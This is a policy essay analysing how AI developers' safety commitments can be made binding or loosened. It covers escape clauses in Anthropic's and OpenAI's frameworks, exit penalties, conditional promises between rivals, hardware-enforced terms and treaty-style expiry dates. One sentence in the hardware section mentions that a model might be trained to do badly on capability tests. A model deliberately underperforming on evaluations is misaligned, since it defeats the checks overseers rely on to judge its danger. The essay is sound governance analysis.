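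His testimony is limited evidence because he was defending a looser policy that he had led, and because it is easy to misjudge years later what one would have done. He might also have preferred a weaker pause clause for other reasons, since a unilateral pause was never one of his core goals. It is also unclear whether a less ambitious policy would have been a loss, since people who relied on the pause pledge might have been better off with a smaller promise that Anthropic kept.

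Karnofsky also hoped that, if political will was strong, governments would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. A company that expects this has another reason to promise less, because its promises could become legal duties. But a company that already meets a high standard may have a reason to promise more, since a law would impose the same burden on its competitors.

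The broadest evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy to stop development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. No developer scored above 50% on it, and eight scored 25% or less.

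Even the four best pause commitments had gaps:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but said nothing about withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already deployed.
- Meta would stop only if its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the duty might disappear if a rival's model could do the same.
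- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

In their frameworks, most developers attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal company tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

Fear of enforcement may be one reason for such wording, but it is probably not the main one. The companies published their frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many wrote them before California passed SB 53. They may have anticipated a law, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to avoid firm commitments. Some of the vagueness is reasonable, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, which SaferAI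 helped design, that measures a young industry against much older ones.

A better test would compare how firmly companies worded their commitments before and after SB 53, and do the same for similar companies the law doesn't cover. Zhu's corpus covers both periods, but his finding that developers mostly weaken existing commitments doesn't isolate the law's effect. For instance, Anthropic softened its pause pledge in October 2024, when no such law existed.

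If enforceability does make companies promise less, a legislature could respond by setting the minimum content of their frameworks. A company would gain nothing by writing a weaker framework, because the attorney general could still enforce the statutory minimum. But legislators would have to choose that minimum, and they could set it too high or too low. Another option is to accept Anthropic's split, which puts modest enforceable duties in one document and ambitious goals in another. This is reasonable if readers understand which is which, but the reaction to the end of the pause pledge suggests that many don't.

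### The public's stake in the decision

The public bears the extra risk when a company's board weakens a safeguard, but there are far too many people to consult. Without an outside enforcer, only those who gain from weakening the safeguard take part in the decision. An attorney general can represent the public, though imperfectly. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware, and the office can demand documents that an ordinary critic can't get.

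A commitment with an outside enforcer also differs from one that nobody can change, because the enforcer can consent to changes. The attorneys general agreed, with conditions, to let a charity's business become a more conventional company, and the company went ahead. That was a far bigger change than moving a testing threshold. An enforcer can also decline to sue over a rule that has stopped making sense, so outdated rules don't all have to be enforced.

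Regulators can give some of that consent in advance. The maker of an AI medical device can submit what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without a new application for each one. Rost rates the FDA's regime for such devices as strong on accountability, since the agency reviews evidence before approval, tracks problems afterwards, and can order changes or withdraw its authorisation. This oversight doesn't seem to have halted the technology's development, as the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025.

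Most of those devices do one narrow task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, and FDA reviewers can still judge whether they work. None used generative AI. A frontier developer would find it much harder to list its future changes, and state attorneys general have far less technical staff than the FDA. Enforcers can consent to sound changes only if they can recognise them, so states would need to build or borrow the expertise to assess changes to AI. The new auditing laws could help, but California's registry of AI auditors doesn't have to exist until 2029.

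The enforcer's own promises may also be time-inconsistent. An attorney general may threaten to oppose any weakening of safety rules, and then face a company that employs thousands of people and can move elsewhere. Giving in may then look best, just as building the dam does once there are houses on the flood plain. A second enforcer in another state makes this less likely, because the company would have to win over both. This is the main benefit of an additional veto, but the drawback for developers is that a good change is also more likely to fail.

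## Commitments that bind only under stated conditions

A commitment can include an escape clause, which states when the developer may loosen the commitment without asking an enforcer for consent. Ideally, the clause releases the developer when, and only when, keeping the commitment would do harm. How close it comes to this depends on the condition it sets, who decides whether that condition is met, what the developer must disclose, and what the developer must still do afterwards.

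### Five wordings

Most escape clauses that AI developers have written address the worry that a careful company will stop while careless rivals carry on. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered sample wording for such a clause. It would let a developer keep scaling up its models if it believed the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe".

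Anthropic's first RSP, from the same month, was stricter. Anthropic (2023) ruled out using other companies' models as the baseline for judging its own, since a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". The example, as Williams and Freund quote it, was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI would help with the defence. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, noted that the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this case.

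Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024 and kept the new wording in version 2.2. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The developer didn't have to be a bad actor and catastrophe didn't have to be imminent, so a competitor with weak security might have been enough.

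OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

| Clause | Condition | Who judges | What the developer must disclose | What duty remains |
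|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model text | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and other remedies have failed | The developer | To staff, board and governments, that its scaling is unsafe | Testing, protective measures, and work towards limits on everyone |
| RSP 1.0 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible | Not specified |
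| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, including its own | Making the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | That it has lowered its requirements, with evidence that it is still safer than the rival | Safeguards stronger than the rival's |
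| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead, and not all rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic | How it compares with rivals, if it relies on the comparison | Its unilateral commitments, such as ASL-3 |

Every clause leaves the final judgement to the company that wants to be released. Of the first four, only OpenAI's limits how far safeguards may fall, and that limit depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and the rival's scored 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3, provided it still thought the overall risk would hardly change. Anthropic's broader clause had no such test and was based on the assumption that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic did attach the clause to its procedure for changing the policy, so the board would presumably have had to approve its use.

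### A duty that applies only in the lead

Version 3.0 of the RSP made freedom the starting point and delay the exception. An appendix, which Anthropic retains in version 3.4, sets out two situations in which the company must delay if necessary:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can, unless it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".
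- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell what that is.

The company also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay for that.

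The change matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company can establish the facts about its rivals in only 30% of cases. In the other 70%, OpenAI's clause would keep it bound because it can't confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's would free it because it can't confirm that it leads or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

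The second duty is also fragile because it stops applying if even one relevant competitor fails to show that it is careful. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of showing this, all four will do so only 41% of the time.

"Highly capable" refers to the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic said in November 2026 it had met. The policy doesn't define "significant lead", but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore struggle to get clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, so the duty to delay probably doesn't apply. Mowshowitz complains that the company now commits to safety only when it is ahead. That is a fair reading of this duty, but the policy's unilateral commitments apply whether or not Anthropic is ahead.

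Anthropic added one real check. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust cannot veto changes to the policy, but it can refuse this approval. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. However, the managers who write the report have much influence over whether it appears to rest on a comparison with rivals, and therefore over whether the check applies.

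### Putting a price on exit

Because emergencies are hard to define in advance, a commitment can instead let its maker leave at any time by accepting a penalty. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyses this arrangement for central banks. A policymaker who suffers from time inconsistency appoints a central banker with a stronger dislike of inflation. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little to help the economy after a shock, so the policymaker keeps the option of dismissing the banker and accepting a penalty for it. The banker can ignore the policymaker's wishes after a small shock, when dismissal isn't worth the penalty, but gives way after an extreme shock, when it would be.

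Suppose a developer has committed to keeping a safeguard. Nine out of ten occasions involve ordinary commercial pressure, and the tenth is a real emergency. Loosening the safeguard benefits the developer by 3 units on an ordinary occasion and by 8 in an emergency. The developer harms the public by 5 units if it loosens the safeguard on an ordinary occasion, and by 20 if it keeps the safeguard in an emergency.

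| Exit cost | Under ordinary pressure | In an emergency | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer loosens | Developer loosens | 4.5 |
| 5 | Developer keeps the rule | Developer loosens | 0 |
| 10 | Developer keeps the rule | Developer keeps the rule | 2 |

A penalty of 1 for breaking the pledge is too small to prevent any breach, while a penalty of 10 prevents every breach, even in an emergency. With a penalty between 3 and 8, the pledge holds on ordinary occasions but not in emergencies, and nobody has to define an emergency or prove that one has occurred. If no penalty in that range is possible, a penalty of 10 is better than a penalty of 1 in this example, but it would be worse if emergencies made up more than a fifth of occasions.

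This works only if the developer has more reason to leave in an emergency than at other times. In AI, commercial pressure may sometimes be stronger. If a rival is about to take the market, loosening the commitment might be worth 12 to the developer with no emergency at all. An exit cost of 5 would let it leave, and a cost above 12 would also trap it in real emergencies. One solution is to set two exit costs, say 5 if an outside body confirms the emergency and 15 if it doesn't. The developer could then leave in a confirmed emergency but would stay bound when it only wants the market. Unlike a veto, this still lets the developer leave if the outside body wrongly denies an emergency and leaving is worth more than 15.

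A fixed exit cost also deters less as the company grows. If revenue rises tenfold and the gains from loosening rise to 30 and 80, an exit cost of 5 is too small to deter either. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation has this weakness, and a penalty set as a share of revenue would deter a growing company better.

Most of the penalty for departing from a voluntary commitment is the public's reaction. In a later article, Lohmann criticises scholars who treat the political penalty for overriding an institution as either infinite or zero. Some departures damage the institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or nobody cares enough to object. AI developers seem to have made many departures of the second kind, since many of the changes Zhu traced went unmentioned.

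Whether the threat of losing trust deters a developer from abandoning a pledge also depends on what people already expect. If outsiders expect the developer to keep its pledge, it would lose their trust by abandoning it, so it keeps the pledge. If they expect the developer to abandon the pledge as soon as it becomes inconvenient, they have already withdrawn their trust, so the developer has none left to lose and abandons the pledge. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. A fine or a forfeited deposit is a more dependable deterrent because the developer pays the same amount whatever people expected.

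Lohmann's model also applies to a company that gives safety decisions to a cautious committee but can overrule it. Suppose the company loses 1 unit of value for each month of delay and 5 units if it overrules the committee. A committee that would prefer a twelve-month delay will ask for five months at most, because the company would overrule anything longer. Outsiders would never see the company overrule the committee, even though the committee wanted a longer delay than it got.

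### Promises that depend on a rival

A developer might accept a pause if its rival paused too. Suppose two developers each promise to be cautious unless the other abandons caution. They each gain 4 a month if both are cautious and 2 a month if neither is. If only one is cautious, it gains 0 a month and the other gains 6.

If both developers start cautious, the promises can hold, because a developer that cheats gains an extra 2 a month until its rival notices, and then loses 2 a month. If both start incautious, neither wants to become cautious alone, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are stable, but both developers prefer the cautious one.

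How long developers stay cautious depends on what each can observe. Suppose the race has a 1 in 12 chance of ending each month, so it lasts a year on average. A developer then gains from cheating only if its rival takes more than about eight months to notice. If the race lasts six months on average, that threshold falls to about four months. So as AI development speeds up, developers have to be able to check on each other faster.

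False alarms can also end the arrangement. If each developer has a 5% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the arrangement has a 29% chance of lasting a year. If they demand better evidence and cut the error rate to 1%, the chance rises to 79%. But better evidence takes longer to collect, which gives a developer that is cheating more time before it is caught.

Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have in place. It doesn't even fully know what their models can do, especially models they are still training or using only internally. He fears that a firm promise tied to such facts could commit Anthropic to something very burdensome that nobody thinks is a good idea. He regards the appendix on competitors mainly as a signal of intentions, and thinks that solving the coordination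 problem would take a different mechanism.

He also doubts that the developers are in this kind of game, because he thinks some companies would welcome a rival's pause. If one of them gains 5 a month when everyone races and only 4 when everyone is cautious, no conditional promise will change its behaviour, however well the others can observe it. But at least two leading developers have described a position much like the one in the example. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Their statements don't prove that either would slow down if the other did, but we would expect such statements if both companies were stuck in the worse outcome.

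The starting point therefore matters a great deal. If two developers had both held Anthropic's old policy, each would have begun with caution and needed a reason to abandon it. Under the new policy, both could wait indefinitely for the other to demonstrate strong safeguards first. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic achieved strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, it would be quite public about having done so and would offer to share privately whatever evidence it couldn't publish. He thinks the conditional commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company behaved this way.

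Another of his arguments favours tying the duty to a lead. In a race, the leader is the most credible party to propose a draw, because everyone can see that it isn't asking out of weakness. A company that pauses alone and falls behind loses that credibility.

Better observation would help under either policy. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could tell each company whether the other was keeping its commitments, without revealing trade secrets. Common limits based on pretraining loss would also need similar checks, because each company would have to trust the others' measurements.

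### Sanctions only for those who sign

Developers can also make binding promises to one another without punishing those who choose not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with punishing everyone who takes risks.

In the model, two developers race for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 steps of work to reach. A safe developer pays a small cost at each step. An unsafe one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If both finish together, they share the prize.

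Ignoring small amounts earned along the way, the prize is worth 50 a round to each of two safe developers. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so it is worth 75 a round to each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The best choice for the pair therefore depends on the risk:

- Below 33%, both do better if both are unsafe.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. At a 50% risk, for example, an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 75 a round on average, and the safe one gets nothing.
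- Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without any help.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. They first let developers punish anyone who is unsafe, which slows both the target and the punisher. If punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, safe behaviour becomes common even when the risk is low and taking it would have been better for both developers. They call this over-regulation. If punishment slows the punisher too much, a lot of unsafe behaviour remains in the middle range of risk, where safety matters most. A regulator could avoid both problems by punishing risk-taking only in that range, but it would have to know the risk in advance, and for a new technology it usually doesn't.

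Developers in the model can then choose whether to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only someone who commits and then cheats can be punished. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to be safe with others who commit, punish those who cheat, and be unsafe with anyone who refuses to commit.

This works because a developer who refuses can't exploit a safe rival. Both will be unsafe and earn the same, so a developer willing to commit loses almost nothing against a refuser. Two committed developers earn 50 each, while two refusers earn 60 each if the risk is 20% and 37.5 if it is 50%. Refusing therefore spreads when the risk is low and committing spreads when it is in the middle range, without a regulator having to measure the risk. The results were similar when an institution, rather than the other developer, punished cheats.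 Sanctions remained essential, because some developers committed and then cheated when sanctions were weak.

The model leaves out harm to outsiders, the feature of AI that worries people most. In the model, a disaster only makes the unsafe developer lose its winnings. If outsiders also lost 1,000 a round, ten times what two safe developers earn together, unsafe development would be worthwhile overall only at risks below about 4%. Developers would still refuse to commit at any risk up to 33%. Between those two levels, opt-in commitments would fail to protect the public, and what the model counts as over-regulation would be justified.

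Other assumptions also favour the opt-in system. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and it knows before the race whether its rival has committed. Developers learn by copying success over many races, which isn't possible if one disaster could end them all. A safe developer also has to become unsafe when it faces a rival that refuses to commit, which is worrying behaviour to require of an AI developer. The model makes a good case for opt-in commitments when the harm falls mostly on those who take the risk. For catastrophic risks, it would make more sense to impose a minimum on everyone and let developers commit to more.

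### Would anyone notice if a developer used its clause?

METR intended its escape clause to be very uncomfortable to use. To invoke it, a developer would have to admit that its own work was no longer safe, which is the exit cost in Lohmann's terms. METR hoped that developers would work hard on safeguards to avoid this admission, and that if one did make it, governments would have a reason to act.

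Karnofsky now expects people to ignore such an announcement, because a company whose tests were still inconclusive would have little evidence to offer. Other developers would learn that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. He says he would tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk if he were writing the clause today. The admission would then be more accurate while the evidence is inconclusive, but it would also be less embarrassing, which would make the commitment easier to abandon.

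Williams and Freund worry instead that a company that kept its pledge and relied on the clause would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little to overall risk, even if it was adding a lot. This objection applies to OpenAI's clause and to the reasoning behind Anthropic's broader one, but not to METR's text, which has no test of added risk.

Small contributions can also add up. If five developers each drop a safeguard and each raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, though together they add five. In other cases the order matters. If terrorists need only one unprotected model, the first developer to drop its safeguards creates nearly all of the danger. Every later developer can truthfully claim to add almost nothing, so one company's recklessness could release all the others from their commitments.

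Anthropic's new policy doesn't remove this incentive, because the company can still justify going ahead by citing the risk from rivals. It does promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own share is small. Having an outsider assess the added risk would be a better safeguard, particularly if they looked at all the developers together.

Nobody has tested METR's prediction or Karnofsky's, because Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking the clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the clause, and concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans and because a last-moment change might have sent a worse signal to rivals.

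His prediction also applied only to a political environment like that of February 2026. If a leading developer had announced in December, after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slowdown, that its work was no longer safe, people would probably have paid more attention than in February, though the developer might still have struggled to prove its case.

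## Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and amendment rules

Someone has to judge whether the condition in an escape clause has been met, and so far that person has nearly always worked for the developer. An expiry date requires less judgment. A developer could bind itself without exceptions until a fixed day, then change the terms afterwards if it wished. This would suit Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research. If the company bound itself to keep the wait until, say, next August, rivals and legislators could plan around it.

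### How long a term should be

Suppose a binding pledge is worth $v$ a month because people can rely on it. Its terms may become wrong, perhaps because a threshold no longer tracks the danger, and from then on the pledge also costs $c$ a month. If the terms go wrong at a constant rate of $r$ a month, the chance that they are still right after $t$ months is $e^{-rt}$. The expected net value of the pledge in that month is

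$$v - c\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)$$

This starts at $v$ and falls as the pledge ages, reaching zero at

$$T = -\frac{\ln(1-v/c)}{r}$$

With $v=1$ and $c=3$, the pledge is worth holding until there is a one-in-three chance that its terms are wrong. That takes about 8 months if $r=0.05$ and about 20 months if $r=0.02$. (If $c$ is no larger than $v$, even a wrong pledge is worth keeping, so it needs no expiry date.)

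Small errors in a pledge's length do little harm. At the faster rate, an 8-month pledge is worth 3.8 in total and a 12-month pledge is worth 3.1, but a pledge longer than about 17.5 months is worse than no pledge.

Anthropic made two large revisions to its framework in a little over three years, in October 2024 and February 2026, which suggests that $r$ for a whole framework is about 0.05 a month. The estimate is crude because a company can revise a rule that was fine or keep one that was wrong. Each revised text contained about 70 commitments by Zhu's count, and any one of them presumably goes wrong less often than the whole document.

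The formula assumes the pledge is made only once. If the parties can renew the pledge and correct it each time, a shorter term is better, and the cost of renewing is the only reason not to renew every week. With a renewal cost of 1, the best term at the faster rate is about 4 months. It approaches 8 months only when renewing costs so much that the pledge is barely worth having.

But the formula also assumes that each month of commitment is worth the same, whatever the length of the term. A four-month promise may be enough for a rival deciding whether to start a training run, but it is of little use to someone choosing a career because of the pledge.

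### Fixed terms enforced by hardware

Something has to stop the developer from releasing itself from a commitment early. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building this safeguard into the chips. Their design seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls everything entering or leaving the chip. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the secret keys that the chip needs to prove anything to outsiders, and could also disable the chip permanently.

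The owner could load a rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, and set a term. Until the term ends, even the owner can't remove the rule, and others can verify that it is in force. Each chip's second processor attaches a signed receipt for its computation to its results, and the next processor adds its own share, which gives a total for a training run that uses thousands of chips. The developer can then prove that training a model took less computation than the limit without revealing the exact figure.

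Most technical locks on a company would need an outsider to hold part of the key. A lock with a fixed term doesn't need anyone to hold a key, but outsiders would have to inspect its design and supply chain before they trusted it.

If every commitment just expired, each developer might fear that the others wouldn't renew. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that participants promise to renew their commitments some time before they expire. Suppose two developers have 12-month commitments that end on the same day, and each promises to renew after nine months. If one doesn't, the other has three months' warning before either is free of its commitment, so the one that leaves gains no head start. However, this means a rule always binds for at least three more months after someone decides it is wrong. The expiry dates also have to match, because the warning is little use to a developer whose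 own commitment runs for another year.

Getting started is harder, because neither developer wants to go first. They could take turns committing a tenth of their chips at a time, so neither is ever much more exposed than the other.

Nobody has built such chips, and Petrie and colleagues describe their mechanisms as rough sketches that may not all be feasible. The enclosure would have to resist tampering by a determined state. The rule must also be precise enough for a processor to check, such as a limit on training compute rather than a requirement that a model be safe. Capability tests fall somewhere in between, because a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Hardware is therefore best at enforcing compute limits, which go out of date especially fast as training gets cheaper.

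### What treaties show

States face a similar choice when they sign treaties, and they often choose an expiry date. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that more than half of a random sample of 234 international agreements had a finite term. According to the excerpt from Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), just over half of environmental agreements have a termination date, compared with more than 80% of economic ones.

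*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) provides the theory behind these figures. Two states can learn how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it. They can sign one agreement for two periods, or two agreements for one period each, with a renegotiation in between to restore the original division. Cautious states should want to renegotiate more when they are less certain how the gains will be divided. But renegotiation is less valuable when other events ("noise") obscure the agreement's effects, because the states will have learned little by the time they meet again.

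*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements. Agreements were more likely to have a limited duration when uncertainty was greater and states were more risk-averse, and less likely when limiting the duration was burdensome.

Noisy test results are a serious problem for AI. While tests remain inconclusive, a company that reviews a rule every eight months might learn nothing new between reviews. A short term before expiry or review is more useful when a rule's effects are easy to observe, such as how much a safeguard costs or how often it blocks harmless requests.

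A finite term can make an agreement possible, as it did for the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. Koremenos argues that the limited term resolved this conflict because every country had reason to comply for a few years if it could bargain again afterwards. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. She considers this series of short agreements a deeper commitment than a permanent human rights treaty so vague that it required little change. Similarly, a strict safety rule that binds a developer for a year may be worth more than a permanent promise to act responsibly.

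The end of the coffee quotas is less encouraging. In 1989 the members failed to agree on a new division of the quotas and suspended them, and prices fell sharply. Koremenos considers the end of the cartel a success because it had done its job of stabilising Latin American economies during the Cold War, though coffee farmers may have disagreed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent only after a trial period. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years. The United States' European allies had demanded this limit because they worried about their security and economies, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. The parties met every few years to review the treaty, and some early fears, such as that it would prevent European integration, proved groundless. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This suited the states with nuclear weapons, but the others gave up a chance to demand faster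 disarmament in return for renewing the treaty.

A finite term also seems to speed up negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, presumably because negotiators bargain harder over terms that may bind them forever. For AI, saving a year of negotiation could matter more than keeping an agreement in force for a few extra years.

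This evidence shows what states choose, which may differ from what works best. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that theories of treaty design neglect one influence on that choice, the agreements that the parties already have with each other. Brazil and the African producers also all stood to lose something if the coffee agreement collapsed, whereas a developer may be glad to see its safety commitment lapse. Treaties are therefore a better guide to agreements between developers, or between governments, than to a developer's promise to the public.

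#### The Montreal adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has no expiry date, but its parties can change its controls without a new treaty. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the technology at least every four years. A party that wants to adjust the limits on a chemical already covered must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that opposed it, usually six months after formal notice.

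Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In London in June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992.

The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and a further round in 1992 moved the date to 1996. If the 1987 limits had been impossible to change, the protocol would have let these countries keep using the main CFCs at half the earlier level.

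This was easier than it would be for AI because scientists could measure the chemicals and increasingly agreed on the harm they did, and because industry was finding substitutes, which made stricter limits cheaper over time. But AI developers could still copy the division between adjustments and amendments, with a quick procedure for changing the numbers in a commitment and a slower one for changing its purpose and scope.

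### Problems with sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a commitment, or its enforceability, on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This prevents lock-in, but the commitment may lapse while people still need it, even if hardly anyone has decided to drop it. The American programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The government could no longer inspect the plants or require them to have security plans, and more than a year later Congress still hadn't revived the programme.

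An AI safety commitment could expire just as a developer reaches a critical capability, when the developer has the strongest reason not to renew it. An eight-month term gives the developer many chances to let the commitment lapse at such a moment. A developer could also time its work around the expiry date, for example by delaying a training run until the limit on it has lapsed.

A long expiry period can leave a commitment in force after its terms have gone wrong. Legislatures often set sunsets of around five years. If the terms go wrong at a rate of 0.05 a month, there is a 95% chance that they will do so within five years and a 70% chance within two. A five-year sunset may be a reasonable limit on a regulator's powers, but it comes too late to correct a technical threshold.

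Deadlines also encourage brinkmanship. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. The Trump administration tried to use the deadline to win a broader agreement, and the two countries extended the treaty just two days before it expired, after a new president took office.

One side may gain bargaining power over time. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. A fast-growing developer is in the same position and should prefer short commitments, because at each renewal it will have more money, customers and influence over legislators. A regulator therefore has reason to want a longer term than the formula suggests.

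Renewal talks can also discourage investment in safeguards. A developer that builds an excellent safeguard shortly before a renewal shows that such a safeguard is affordable, and the next rule may require it, so the developer may do better to wait. With a longer term, the developer can benefit from the work for some time before anyone raises the standard.

#### The default at expiry

How well a sunset clause works depends largely on what happens if the parties don't agree to renew it. Suppose an updated rule would benefit the public by 6 and leave the developer worse off by 2, a joint gain of 4. Suppose also that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by agreeing, using side concessions to even out their shares.

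| Default if talks fail | Public's result without a deal | Developer's result without a deal | Public's result with a deal | Developer's result with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule lapses | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The old rule continues | 5 | −4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| The developer must stop work | 3 | −10 | 8.5 | −4.5 |

The developer and the public's negotiator adopt the same updated rule in every row, but the public gets far less if the old rule would lapse without a deal. In that case the developer extracts concessions worth 4 for agreeing to a rule that leaves it 2 worse off. If the developer would have to stop work without a deal, the public's negotiator has the most power and might use it to demand concessions unrelated to safety. That default is also the worst if the talks fail by accident, with a joint result of −7, compared with 0 if the old rule lapses and 1 if it stays in force.

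Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar choice for chips. When a set of rules expires, a chip could stop working or return to a simple and fairly restrictive baseline, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. The baseline seems the better choice for most safety commitments, because a developer that failed to renew would still have to maintain a minimum level of protection but would not have to shut down.

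Chips that stop working when their licence expires are still useful if a regulator wants to be able to switch off a particular developer's chips. An order to stop is unreliable because the owner can block the signal, whereas an expiring licence needs no signal. But whoever issues the renewals can then shut down the chips by withholding them, and if that body ceases to function, every chip that depends on it stops.

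A clause can also protect people who relied on the old terms. Many investment treaties cover existing investments for ten years or more after a state withdraws. An AI commitment could similarly continue to apply to any model trained while it was in force, so a developer couldn't train a model under one set of promises and release it under another.

### Who must agree, and who can see

A commitment without an expiry date can still be revised if someone has the power to amend it. As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, changes to the Trust's powers normally need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees. The required majority rises as the Trust gains its powers, because the company expected to have more experience by then and less need to experiment. The announcement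 gave no percentages.

The override is sensible because without it, a badly designed Trust or a misguided group of trustees could become permanent. Raising the required majority over time makes sense if most design errors come to light early. But stockholders are a poor check on loosening commitments. They all profit from the company's growth, so requiring more of them to agree adds few people with different interests.

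The European Commission, whose staff don't profit from AI companies, can change the AI Act's compute threshold. Article 51(3) of the Act directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

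Heim and Koessler criticise the Act's instructions to the Commission. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, but cheaper hardware doesn't make a model of a given size more dangerous. The Act omits two of Heim and Koessler's reasons for moving the threshold, new knowledge about risk and changes in society's defences. It also defines the models it is concerned with by comparison with the most advanced ones, which they take to mean that the threshold should move as those models advance.

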